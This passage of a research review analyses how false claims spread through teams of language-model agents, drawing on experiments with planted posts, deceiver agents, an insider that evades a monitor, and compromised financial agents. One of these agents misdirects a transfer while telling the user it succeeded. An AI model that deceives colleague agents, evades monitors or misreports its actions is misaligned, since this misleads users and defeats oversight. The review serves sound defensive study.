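| Liu and colleagues | One trading agent | News and the agent's instructions | Any changed decision | 26.67% |
| Yan and colleagues | One trading agent | News and social posts | Monthly return | 11.59% to 5.26% |

The 93.1% and 26.67% figures measure different events. A team would almost never shift its answer by four letters without an attack, so the attacker caused nearly all of the 93.1%. The honest agents in the debates, by contrast, were already wrong 31% of the time. The amount of false material also varied, from a single post to 69% of everything the agent retrieved.

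One experiment can yield very different figures depending on how success is defined. In the debates, the insider lowered its colleagues' accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. The success rate was 68.5% when success meant that most of the honest agents chose the insider's answer and the monitor failed to identify the insider. The make-up of the target can matter just as much. The same false items changed the trading action in 75% of runs with a single agent, but in only 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator.

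A fair comparison of the routes would require sending the same false claim to the same team by each one. Yan and colleagues come closest. They attacked the same type of adaptive agent in two ways over the same month. Fake news lowered its return by 6.33 percentage points compared with real news, and falsified trading records lowered it by 5.93 points compared with a run that had no news. The two losses are similar, but the falsehoods were different and the agent worked alone.

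## Why do agents accept a colleague's false claim and repeat it?

An agent in a team usually has good reason to believe its colleagues. The coordinator in the portfolio team doesn't read the news, so it must either use the news analyst's report or decide without news. Most reports are honest, and a coordinator that believed none of them would gain nothing from having analysts. But a false report comes in the same form as the true ones, and the coordinator tends to treat it the same way.

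*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge* (2024) was an early demonstration with language-model agents. The researchers altered the facts stored in one agent's model and trained it to argue persuasively. Honest agents in the same conversation then accepted the false facts and repeated them. The models used are long out of date, and more recent experiments better distinguish the reasons agents accept false claims.

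### Trust usually pays

Ko, Shin et al. (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an agent in roughly the coordinator's position. This "representative" agent read answers from five colleagues, each with a short reason, and then gave the final answer. The researchers varied how many of the colleagues were told to argue for a particular wrong answer, from none to all five. They tested six language models, mostly from 2024, on exam questions, questions about social stereotypes and questions about choosing software tools.

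When all five colleagues were honest, listening to them usually helped or did no harm. GPT-4o answered 46.8% of hard science and mathematics questions correctly on its own, and 53.8% after reading five honest answers. An agent that ignored its colleagues would not have been misled by false answers, but it would have missed this gain of seven percentage points.

The experiment probably understates the problem for a coordinator that never sees the news, because the representative agent could try to solve each question itself and such a coordinator can't. But it may overstate the problem in another way. The instructions told the representative agent to choose its answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so some of what looks like social pressure may be the agent following instructions.

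### A plausible reason comes with the claim

A language model can write a fluent argument for a false claim as easily as for a true one. The agent that receives it then has to judge the argument as well as the claim, and features of the argument unrelated to its truth can affect the agent's decision.

A longer argument can make agents more likely to accept a false claim. Ko and colleagues gave a representative agent four honest colleagues and one false one, then lengthened the false colleague's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On the stereotype questions, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, fell by three to four percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points on questions where the accompanying text stated the answer, but almost nothing where the correct answer was that the text gave too little information. In one case, the honest colleagues each gave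 the right answer in a sentence, while the false one argued for five sentences that there was too little information. The representative agent sided with the false colleague and repeated its wording.

The quality of the argument also matters. When three of the five colleagues were false and every agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, the representative agent got 29.9% of the exam questions right. Its accuracy fell to 22.6% when the false colleagues ran on the 14B model. The representative agent was not told which model had written which answer, so the difference had to come from the text. False colleagues running on GPT-4o, a more capable model, lowered accuracy only to 25.2%. Ko et al. suggest that an argument is more persuasive when it comes from a model of the same family.

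Adding rhetoric had less consistent effects. Telling the colleagues who made the false claim to stress their expertise, their logic or the reader's emotions did not further reduce the 7B model's accuracy, and sometimes raised it slightly. The 14B model's accuracy fell by up to seven points on stereotype questions that the text left open, but did not fall on those that the text answered.

Presentation matters in trading too, since Wang and Saxena's false report stopped working once they removed its signs of credibility.

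### Several colleagues seem to agree

Most of the models held up fairly well when one or two out of five colleagues gave false information, but did much worse when three did. The table shows the accuracy Ko et al. measured on the science and mathematics questions when the same model ran every agent in the team.

| Model | No false colleagues | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 32.5% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
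| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.5% | 40.8% | 26.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.2% | 34.2% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.0% | 37.2% | 30.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.7% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 15.2% |

Agents showed the same pattern on easy questions, where they had less reason to doubt their own answers than on these hard ones. GPT-4o answered 97.4% of one set of stereotype questions correctly when its colleagues were honest, but only 16.7% when all five gave false information.

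Ko and colleagues modelled their test on the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people often went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. When they asked a representative agent to explain one of its errors, it said it had followed "the majority of the responses". A model's account of its own reasoning isn't always accurate, but this one is consistent with the results.

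Following a majority is sensible if the colleagues reached their answers separately and are usually right. In this experiment, the false colleagues agreed because the researchers had given them all the same wrong answer to defend. None of them had reached it separately, though they gave different arguments and seemed to hold separate opinions.

### Why a repetition looks like new evidence

We can calculate the size of this mistake. Suppose the coordinator must judge whether a company has lost a major contract, and before reading any reports it puts the odds at 1 to 1. Suppose also that an analyst reports a loss in 60% of cases where there has been one and in 20% of cases where there hasn't. A report of a loss is then three times as likely if the company has lost the contract as if it hasn't.

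Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio. One report makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 3/4, or 75%. If three analysts investigate independently and all report a loss, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 27/28, or about 96%.

Now suppose only the first analyst investigates, and the other two read its report and repeat it. They would have repeated it whether or not the company had lost the contract, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1. The correct odds are 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 to 1, or 75%, however many copies arrive.

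A coordinator that mistakes the copies for independent reports will still reach 96%. Its odds are nine times too high, even though its arithmetic is correct and the two copying analysts were sincere.

In practice, an agent that repeats a claim has often done more than copy it but less than independent work. Suppose the second analyst quickly checks the report before repeating it, and passes it on 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that the report is true by 1.5, from 3:1 to 4.5:1, or a probability of 82%.

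A coordinator that treated all agreement as copying would make the opposite mistake, settling on 75% when three independent reports justified 96%. To avoid both mistakes, it needs a record of where each analyst got the claim, but the trading messages described at the start of this report have no field for that. Some defences therefore trace claims to their origin.

### Why a persistent voice can win

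The same error can build up if one agent repeats itself and the others keep adjusting. Suppose four agents each hold a belief between 0 (the claim is certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Three honest agents start at 0. The fourth, a compromised agent, stays at 1 whatever it hears. In every round, each honest agent replaces its belief with the average of all four beliefs.

If the honest agents currently hold belief b, the average is (3b + 1)/4. Its distance from 1 is:

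**1 − (3b + 1)/4 = ¾(1 − b)**

Each round therefore leaves three quarters of the remaining distance. The distance was 1 at the start, so it is (3/4)^t after t rounds, and the honest agents' belief is:

**1 − (3/4)^t**

That is 25% after one round, 44% after two, 58% after three and 94% after ten. The compromised agent has offered no evidence since its first message, but the honest agents count its view again every round.

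The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed repeated averaging in 1974 as a model of how groups reach agreement. The calculation here makes the strong assumptions that honest agents give the compromised agent as much weight as any other agent and never return to their own evidence. If each honest agent instead gave half weight to its original evidence and half to the group average, its belief would reach only 19% after three rounds and could never exceed 20%.

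The outcome also depends on whether the compromised agent stays. If it speaks once and leaves, the honest agents all move to 25% and then average among themselves. Their belief stays there instead of falling back to zero, because they all hold the same view.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports roughly this pattern of growth. After one of six agents planted false claims, the share of false claims in the team's output rose from 8.2% in the first round to 14.6% in the fifth, with a smaller increase each round. This is weak support because the paper is inconsistent. It lists the rate of false claims in runs without planted ones as 1.8% in one table and 0.6% in another, and it gives one model different names in the set-up and the results.

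### A test with scattered evidence

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran a better experiment in *When Truth Is Distributed*, giving each agent in a team a different part of the evidence, as in a trading team. They wrote 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place, and asked teams of five agents where it ended up. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Each agent plays one character and knows only what that character saw.

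No agent sees every move. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move, and Lucas can't tell from what he sees that it was the last. But the four agents other than Hannah have enough information between them to work out the answer.

Each team played every story under two conditions. In the honest condition, all five agents reported truthfully. In the false condition, the agent in Hannah's position knew the right answer and tried to prevent the others from finding it. Everything else stayed the same. The deceiver used one of three kinds of lie, each in 40 stories:

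- It invented a later move, such as the turnip going back into the bottle.
- It claimed to have seen the object in its old place after the final move.
- It took a true report from a colleague about an earlier location and claimed to have received it after the final move.

Some of the honest evidence seemed to support the lie. Mason, another character, truthfully said that he had last seen the turnip in the bottle.

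The agents voted privately five times: before hearing from anyone, after reading one another's testimony, and after each of three rounds of discussion. They could also answer "unknown". In both conditions, Yan and colleagues left out the vote of the agent in Hannah's position and counted a majority when at least three of the other four agreed. They ran each condition 360 times in total, and all agents on a team used the same model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5).

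Before the exchange, no team had a correct majority in either condition, and more than three quarters of the votes were "unknown". The table shows what happened next. The middle column is calculated from the final results and the changes the researchers report.

| Outcome | After reading the testimony | After three rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct majority, honest condition | 61.7% | 72.5% |
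| Correct majority, false condition | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the deceiver's answer, false condition | 27.5% | 43.3% |

Discussion raised the share of honest teams with a correct majority by 10.83 percentage points. When the testimony was false, discussion also raised the share of teams with a majority for the deceiver's answer, by 15.83 points, mainly because undecided teams adopted that answer.

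But most of the damage came before the discussion. The two conditions ended 58.33 points apart in correct majorities, and about 85% of that gap had appeared once the agents had read the testimony. Under repeated averaging, the gap would have grown more slowly, with the first exchange producing less than half of the effect seen after three rounds. These agents seem to have given the false testimony a great deal of weight when they first read it.

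The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% somewhat exaggerates how often the agents were fooled. The instructions said that at most one participant might be unreliable, and under that rule two different endings fitted the testimony in the false condition. "Unknown" was therefore a defensible answer, and 42% of these runs ended without a majority for any location. A majority chose the deceiver's answer in 43.3% of runs in the false condition, compared with 4.4% in the honest condition, which is a fairer measure of how often the agents were fooled.

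The three agents who had not seen the final move cited Lucas, the honest witness, about as often as Hannah, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed Hannah's false account and 25.4% endorsed Lucas's true one. Lies that invented a later move did the most damage, probably because they contradict very little. Lucas did see the turnip go into the pantry, and Hannah only adds a false claim that it was moved afterward.

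Yan and colleagues also traced how each account spread. An agent that cites the original testimony is one step away from it, and an agent that cites that agent's message is two steps away. By the last round, agents that cited only the false account were an average of 2.66 steps from the testimony, while those that cited only the true account were 1.33 steps away. Most of the false account's support in these chains was therefore repetition, which an inattentive reader could mistake for corroboration. Of the agents that cited only the true account in the first round, 83% were also citing the false one by the second. Only 38% of those that began by citing only the false account had added the true one. Fewer than 45% of the agents that knew both accounts voted for the truth.

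A further test, with GPT-5.5 only, removed the deceiver after it had testified. The result was close to that when the deceiver stayed and argued. The remaining four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 stories (77.5%) when the departing agent had told them nothing useful, and in about 31% when it had given a false account. The false account therefore did much more harm than the loss of a witness. It also continued to influence the agents after the deceiver left, as in the averaging example. After three rounds without the deceiver, 273 messages from honest agents still cited its account, and 197 of those messages endorsed it.

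Agents with no evidence of their own were less likely to accept the false answer, but no more likely to find the correct one. When three such observers read the finished discussions, they reached a majority for the deceiver's answer in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. The observers were correct in 32 runs and the participants in 31. When the observers joined the discussion instead, majorities for the deceiver's answer fell by 90% across the whole group, but correct majorities also fell. The observers cited both accounts but rarely endorsed either.

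### When a worse result does not mean a false belief

A team can also do worse after someone tampers with its messages even if its members' beliefs hardly change. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had agents play the stag hunt, a standard cooperation game in which each player chooses Stag or Hare. Hare always yields 2. Stag yields 4 if enough players choose it and 0 otherwise, so it is worth choosing only if enough others are likely to choose it too.

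The agents took turns, and each could read the earlier players' choices and reasons. The researchers designated some agents as corrupted. When a corrupted agent chose Stag, the software changed the public record to Hare, and vice versa. It also had the model write a reason for the altered choice, and used that choice to score the game.

In teams of five that needed three Stags, the hunt succeeded in 97.2% of rounds with one corrupted agent and in 12.3% with four. Most of this drop came from the scoring, which used the flipped choices, rather than from a loss of trust. If all five agents choose Stag and the software flips four of those choices, only one Stag is left and the hunt fails. When Liu and colleagues rescored the rounds using the agents' original choices, success fell only to 77.8%.

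The remaining drop, from 97.2% to 77.8%, is at most a rough guide to the effect on the agents' decisions, because these games had no matching runs without corruption. The altered messages were also accurate in one sense, since an agent that read "Hare" learned which choice would count. An agent that then switched to Hare could have been adjusting sensibly to the rules rather than being deceived. A test of deception alone would have to change the messages but not the scored choices, and Liu and colleagues say they did not run one.

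Agents in the experiment closely followed what their colleagues appeared to be doing. Honest agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when every earlier public choice had been Stag than when none had, though this is only a correlation. A simple rule that treats the public choices as true and calculates whether Stag is worth the risk matched 83% of the honest agents' decisions. Giving less weight to players whose past choices had not matched the outcome raised this only to 85%.

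### Do stronger models resist better?

Larger models don't consistently resist false claims better than smaller ones in studies that compare them. On the science and mathematics questions, GPT-4o stayed more accurate than GPT-4o mini at every level of pressure. But Qwen2.5 14B started ahead of the 7B version and fell well behind it when all five colleagues gave false answers. The difference was larger on yes-or-no questions about whether a task needed an outside tool. When three colleagues gave false answers, the 7B model got 46.4% right and the 14B model got 8.8%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

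Ko and colleagues compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model built to reason at length before answering. Each served as the representative agent and answered stereotype questions about race, with three colleagues making false claims. o4-mini was right more often than GPT-4o when the answer was in the text (88.4% against 79.2%), but less often when the text left the question open (66.8% against 88.2%). Extra reasoning seems to help most when there is something definite to check the claim against.

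The newer models in *When Truth Is Distributed* also show no pattern. Grok-4.5 recovered the truth most often when everyone was honest and least often when one agent lied, and its rate of correct majorities fell by 79 points. Many of its failures were "unknown" answers, whereas DeepSeek-v4-pro more often settled on the deceiver's answer. The lie increased the share of votes for the deceiver's answer by 38 to 44 points, and there was no statistically detectable difference among the three models.

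A model's resistance also doesn't carry over reliably from one task to another. Gemma 3 12B was the most easily misled of the six models in the table, and it gave almost no correct answers when all its colleagues gave it false information. But the trained insider in Ju and colleagues' number game had no effect on it. In Wang and Saxena's trading tests, GPT-5 was about as easy to mislead as GPT-4o.

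Some models may seem resistant to false claims because they fail to use what colleagues say. In the stag hunt, the oldest and smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the face-value rule in only about 62% of its decisions, while several others matched it in 86% to 96%. It was harder to sway partly because it responded less to the other players. The 7B Qwen model may have held up against five colleagues making false claims for a similar reason, since five honest colleagues had not improved its score on those science and mathematics questions. Models that are better at using honest reports may also be more easily misled by false ones, which would also fit Grok-4.5's results.

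None of these tests shows how the newest models would perform with more reasoning. Yan and colleagues set the reasoning effort to low for GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5, and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek-v4-pro.

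## Does a team amplify a false report or dampen it?

A false report often changes what several agents in a team say, but it tends to move the team's final forecast less than it moved the agent that first believed it. Two studies of financial teams seem to disagree about this, mostly because they measured different things. Sua and colleagues planted pessimistic posts in one analyst's reading and found that only about half of the shift in the analyst's view carried over to the coordinator. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) corrupted one member of a seven-agent system and reported almost four times as much harm across the system as in that member.

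### How much false pessimism reached the coordinator

In Sua and colleagues' study, three analyst agents covered social media, news and company fundamentals and reported to one coordinator. A risk controller and an executor then turned the coordinator's view into trades. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and traded only Apple shares, in a replay of the market from 1 November to 1 December 2021. Every day, the attacker added strongly negative posts about Apple to the material the social media analyst read.

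The researchers varied the planted share of what the analyst read from 15% to 75%. They assumed that these posts would get past any filter, so they didn't test how hard it is for an attacker to plant them.

The paper's measure, the belief signal shift, is the average forecast under attack minus the average clean forecast. Suppose the clean forecasts on two days are 0.6 and 0.4, and the forecasts under attack are −0.2 and 0.2. The differences are −0.8 and −0.2, so the belief signal shift is their average, −0.5. Comparing the analyst's shift with the coordinator's shows how much of the false pessimism passes from one to the other. The paper does not define the units of the forecasts, so the shifts are more useful for comparing agents than as predicted returns.

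The table gives the averages over five runs. Returns are for the whole month, in percentage points.

| Planted share of posts | Analyst's shift | Coordinator's shift | Coordinator's as a share of analyst's | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.777 | −0.409 | 53% | −0.6 |
| 30% | −1.084 | −0.544 | 50% | −3.2 |
| 45% | −1.204 | −0.544 | 45% | −3.6 |
| 60% | −1.291 | −0.642 | 50% | −4.3 |
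| 75% | −1.413 | −0.594 | 42% | −4.4 |

A small number of planted posts shifted the analyst's forecasts substantially, and five times as many posts less than doubled the shift. However many posts were planted, the coordinator moved about half as far as the analyst, presumably because it also heard from two analysts who had not read them.

Simple averaging would have dampened the lie more. If the coordinator had weighted all three analysts equally, and the other two had not changed their forecasts, it would have moved a third as far as the social media analyst, or −0.259 at the lowest dose. It actually moved −0.409, so it evidently gave the alarming report more than equal weight.

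When planting rose from 15% to 30%, the shift in the coordinator's forecast grew by a third, but the loss grew from 0.6 to 3.2 points. A trade depends on the forecast's final value as well as the size of its shift, so a modest shift can turn a purchase into a sale.

### One agent against several designs of team

For comparison, Sua and colleagues had a single agent read the social posts, news and fundamentals and choose the portfolio itself. They also tested three teams with extra coordinators. This table shows the shift in the last forecast before trading and the change in the month's return.

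| Design | Forecast shift, 15% planted | Forecast shift, 75% planted | Change in return, 15% planted | Change in return, 75% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.148 | −1.386 | −5.2 | −5.4 |
| One coordinator | −0.409 | −0.594 | −0.6 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.281 | −0.480 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Bullish and bearish coordinators | −0.403 | −0.590 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Coordinators for pairs of sources | −0.314 | −0.397 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

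The single agent's forecast moved nearly three times as far as the one-coordinator team's at the lowest dose, and more than twice as far at the highest. But the team's financial advantage had mostly disappeared at the highest dose, where the team lost 4.4 points and the single agent lost 5.4.

Adding a second coordinator made the team's forecast move less at every dose, and the loss never exceeded 2.4 points. Both coordinators read all three analysts' reports and exchanged views before the system combined their forecasts.

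The bullish and bearish design was meant as a defence. One coordinator looks only for reasons to buy, the other only for reasons to sell, and another agent combines their views. Sua and colleagues argue that this limits how far a one-sided attack can dominate. The returns support them, but the forecasts don't. The combined forecast moved almost exactly as far as the plain coordinator's and further than either the bullish or bearish view, so the agent that combined the views seems to have made the false pessimism stronger. With 15% of posts planted, the bullish coordinator's view moved by −0.138, the bearish one's by −0.036, and the combined forecast by −0.403.

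The messages from 5 November suggest why the trades held up anyway. The bullish coordinator's forecast was still strongly positive and the bearish coordinator's was negative, so the combined forecast was close to zero and the team kept its position. With two ordinary coordinators, both individual forecasts and the combined forecast were negative that day.

In the design with pairs of sources, three coordinators each compare two sources: fundamentals with social media, social media with news, and news with fundamentals. Another agent combines their forecasts and is instructed to discount outliers and favour agreement. At the lowest dose, the three coordinators moved by −0.368, −0.523 and −0.029. The smallest shift presumably belongs to the coordinator that doesn't use social media.

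The average of those three shifts is −0.307, and the combined forecast moved by −0.314, so there is no sign here that the last agent discounted the coordinators the attack had misled. At the highest dose, the combined forecast moved somewhat less than the average, −0.397 against −0.467. The design is also weak because two of its three pairs include the poisoned source. This makes the honest pair the outlier, so an agent that favours agreement could end up favouring the false report.

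Sua and colleagues also ran the attack on TradingAgents, the published system with debating researchers. Its social media analyst was misled about as badly as the one in their own system, shifting by −0.788 with the fewest planted posts and −1.369 with the most. The final forecast shifted by only −0.247 and −0.152, respectively, perhaps because the debate cancelled some of the pessimism when there were more posts. The return fell by about two points regardless of the number of posts.

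### Random posts and a second model

Posts with a random mood had a much weaker effect than consistently negative ones. When 15% of posts were planted, the negative posts moved the analyst's forecasts ten times as far. But the random posts are the study's clearest case of a report gaining strength as it was passed on. The coordinator moved further than the analyst at every level of planting. At the lowest level, the coordinator moved by 0.091 and the analyst by 0.077, and at the highest, the coordinator moved by 0.360 and the analyst by 0.280. The cause is unclear. The random posts had a small, positive effect on returns.

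Sua and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Random posts now pushed the analyst's forecasts down instead of up, by 0.368 at the lowest dose. The direction of the effect therefore depended on the model, which makes it harder to treat random posts as neutral noise.

The main result for forecasts held up. Under the negative posts, Qwen's coordinator moved by −0.554 to −0.871, again about half as far as the analyst, while the single agent moved by −1.459 to −1.902. The bullish and bearish design and the paired-source design both cut the downward shift to about 0.4 or less, so separating opposing views did dampen the shift in this model's forecasts.

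Other results did not hold up with Qwen. At the lowest dose of planted posts, two ordinary coordinators moved slightly further than one, −0.634 against −0.554. At the highest dose, the ordinary one-coordinator team lost more than the single agent, 6.1 points of return against 4.7, although Sua and colleagues describe the ranking of designs as stable across the two models.

### What one month of Apple can show

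The changes in Sharpe ratio are the least reliable numbers in the study. The ratio is annualised from about 21 daily returns, and a year has 252 trading days. If those returns are independent and the true ratio is small, its standard error is roughly √(252/21), or about 3.5. The negative posts changed the one-coordinator team's ratio by +0.9 at the lowest dose and by about −6 at higher ones. The attacked and clean runs cover the same days, so some of the error cancels when they are compared. Averaging five runs doesn't remove the rest, because all five used the same month.

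In the test of TradingAgents, the attack at the lowest dose reduced the team's return by 2.1 points, but the ratio rose by 7.8 because volatility also fell. Sua and colleagues warn against reading the higher ratio as a benefit, and they check their conclusions against returns and volatility.

Sua and colleagues also argue that more shares and more months would make the estimates more precise without changing how the falsehood spreads. This may be too optimistic, because the weight a coordinator gives to bad news on social media probably depends on what the other analysts are reporting at the time. If the company's accounts were also poor, honest reports would support the lie instead of diluting it. They note that in a long bear market a negative story can agree with the fundamentals.

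GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, so it may also have learned during training how Apple's shares performed in 2021, even though the agents received only data available on each date. If it had learned that the shares did well, false pessimism might have swayed it less, making the attack look weaker than it would be in a month after its training data ended. This matters less for the comparison between a single agent and a team, since both used the same model. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used market data from after its models' training and also found every team design harder to mislead, on average, than a single agent.

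### Counting the harm in every agent

Rahman and colleagues studied a system that handles money transfers and investment requests. Its seven specialists cover policy, risk, fraud, compliance, customer service, financial analysis and portfolio management. A router decides which of them to consult. For a transfer, the policy, risk, fraud and compliance agents report first. A decision engine then approves or rejects the request, and the customer service agent carries it out. All these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

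The researchers ran each request twice from the same starting database, once clean and once under attack. In the record they printed of one $3,875 transfer, the risk agent read that the customer was medium risk but reported low risk. The compliance agent gave the wrong expiry date for an identity check. The decision engine approved the transfer, and the customer service agent sent the money to the wrong account but told the user it had gone to the right one.

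For every agent that took part, Rahman and colleagues scored how far its output under attack deviated from its output in the clean run. The score is the average of two AI judges' ratings and a formula that compares numbers, names, wording, approval or rejection, and blocking. They then calculated:

**harm amplification = total deviation of all agents ÷ total deviation of the attacked agents**

If the attacked agent deviates by 0.2 and the others by 0.6 in total, harm amplification is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

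The researchers tested four kinds of attack, each in three scenarios. They also tested defences, including their own IntegrityGuard, but the figures below come from runs without defences. Impact is a separate score from 0 to 1 for how badly the whole run went. Clean runs averaged between 0.04 and 0.06.

| Attack | Attack success | Deviation of attacked agents | Deviation of all agents | Harm amplification | Impact |
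|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised specialist | 58.00% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several agents colluding | 68.67% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted shared context | 70.67% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 60.42% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.49 |

Corrupting the context that several agents share had the highest success rate, but it beat collusion by only three successes out of 150 attack requests, 50 in each of three scenarios. An attack also counted as successful if the false information entered the run and the system completed the task without blocking it, even if the final decision was correct.

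The impact score is a better guide to the outcome than harm amplification, and it ranks the attacks differently. A single compromised specialist had by far the highest harm amplification but the lowest impact. Delayed attacks had the highest impact, although they triggered only on every third request and the percentages imply only 16 or 17 attacks per scenario.

### Why the ratio is high even if nothing spreads

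Harm amplification can't show dampening. The total for all agents includes the attacked ones, so the ratio can be rewritten as:

**harm amplification = 1 + (deviation of the other agents ÷ deviation of the attacked agents)**

Deviations are never negative, so the ratio can't fall below 1. The paper reports one value below 1 (0.993, for a run with a defence), presumably because of rounding or separate scoring by the judges.

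The ratio also tends to rise with the number of agents. Suppose six agents each deviate by 0.1 for reasons unrelated to any attack. Harm amplification is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 if the attacker targeted one agent, and 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 if the attacker targeted three. An attack that had no effect would therefore look most amplified when it targeted a single agent, and the table shows the same pattern.

Some unrelated deviation is almost certain, because a language model seldom writes the same report twice. When Na and colleagues reran their trading experiments with the models' deliberate randomness switched off, the attack success rates still differed by 4.2 percentage points on average between repetitions. Rahman and colleagues would have had to compare clean runs with each other and subtract the difference to remove this variation. Their procedure includes only one clean run per request, so a change of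 wording counts towards harm whatever caused it. As printed, their formula also assigns some deviation to an agent that neither approves nor rejects in either run, although its position has not changed.

One of their scenarios suggests that this variation is large. The attacker controlled only the customer service agent, which acts last and redirected the transfer to another account. Its false information can't have reached the specialists that reported before it, yet harm amplification was still 3.66. The attacked agent deviated by 0.27 and all agents together by 0.98, so the other 0.71 came from agents that had mostly finished their work before the attack began.

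We can use that 0.71 as a rough estimate of ordinary variation. In the scenario where the attacker lowered the risk agent's rating, the other agents deviated by 0.85. Subtracting 0.71 leaves 0.14, which reduces harm amplification from 4.62 to about 1.6. This corrected figure could be quite inaccurate, because the two scenarios may have involved different requests and the attacked agent's own score also contains some ordinary variation. Still, most of the reported amplification may have little to do with the spread of false information.

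Rahman and colleagues also did not run a single agent on the same requests, so we can't tell from their results whether dividing the work among seven specialists made the outcome better or worse.

### The same team under both measures

Applying the harm amplification formula to the trading teams shows how the two studies can both be right. The table uses the absolute sizes of the forecast shifts that occurred when 15% of posts were planted, as reported by Sua and colleagues, with the social media analyst as the attacked agent. It leaves out the news and fundamentals analysts, whose shifts the paper does not report.

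| Design | Harm amplification | Shift in final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.00 | −1.148 |
| One coordinator | 1.53 | −0.409 |
| Two coordinators | 2.11 | −0.281 |
| Bullish and bearish coordinators | 1.86 | −0.403 |
| Coordinators for pairs of sources | 2.56 | −0.314 |

The single agent has the lowest possible harm amplification because the false report can't spread to other agents, but it has the worst final forecast because no other agent can correct it. Two coordinators have higher harm amplification than one because the false report changes more agents' forecasts, but the final forecast changes less.

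A false claim can therefore affect more agents but change the decision less. For an investor, the final forecast and the trade matter more than the number of agents affected. The wider spread could still do harm later if those agents saved the claim and used it in another decision.

### Where the dampening comes from

Discussion among the agents may contribute little to the dampening. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had teams of three agents debate questions about common sense, facts and morals. Some agents received a false passage, but none was trying to deceive the others. For comparison, the researchers had the same model answer each question three times without discussion, included the passage in the same number of those attempts, and took the majority answer.

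When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than this simple count. Debate did worse on the moral questions for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when it ended in a vote. The two other agents protected the team mainly by outnumbering the misinformed one, and talking to it sometimes weakened that protection. Debate helped only when two or three agents had read the false passage. It then improved accuracy by up to 24 points when the team voted, though one model benefited on only some tasks.

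Becker and colleagues also found that a true passage can spread more effectively than a false one. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the harm. The gap was smaller on factual questions and absent for one model.

Honest agents can outvote a deceiver only if they have some basis for a different answer. In the story experiment, where most of the honest agents had not seen the last move, Yan and colleagues found that one deceiver reduced the share of correct individual votes by 50.6 percentage points and the share of correct majorities by 58, so taking the majority made the damage slightly larger. A trading team would be in a similar position if only one analyst covered a subject and the others had nothing to compare its report with.

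A decision rule with a threshold can also turn a small falsehood into a large error. In the transfer system, the decision engine has instructions to reject any request rated medium risk or higher. An honest report on the $3,875 transfer should therefore have stopped it, and changing "medium" to "low" removed that obstacle. Rahman and colleagues recommend testing such rules with small changes near the threshold. Their scenarios with one compromised specialist fit this explanation. A false stock price raised the impact score from 0 to 0.05, while a falsely lowered risk rating raised it from 0.08 to 0.31.

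## Does it matter which agent is deceived and how opinions are combined?

Both matter a great deal, but no design resisted every attack in Na and colleagues' trading experiments. Attacks that reached a single agent succeeded between 0.3% and 98.9% of the time, depending on the agent's role, how the team combined opinions into a decision, and whether the attacker wanted the team to buy or sell.

Na and colleagues first attacked different roles in a team modelled on TradingAgents, running on GPT-4.1. They then compared four simpler teams that combined three analysts' reports in different ways, using GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, both from 2025. The teams received prices, news and Reddit posts about Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin for the 61 New York trading days from January to March 2026. Each day they had to buy, sell or hold each asset, making 305 decisions per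 test.

### What counts as a success

Na and colleagues count only "attackable" days, when the team's decision without the attack differed from the attacker's target. They exclude other days because an attack aimed at causing a sale changes nothing if the team would have sold anyway. The success rate is the share of attackable days on which the attacked team chose the target.

Without an attack, the team modelled on TradingAgents bought 122 times, held 103 times and sold 80 times. An attacker who wants a sale therefore has 225 decisions to try to change, and one who wants a purchase has 183. False news produced a sale in about 49 of the 225 cases, a success rate of 21.8%.

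This measure leaves out decisions that an attack pushes away from the target. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Na and colleagues changed the market analyst's objective to favour buying. The attack succeeded on 40.4% of attackable days, or about 19 of 48. But the team bought less often overall than in the clean run, so the attack must have prevented more purchases than it caused.

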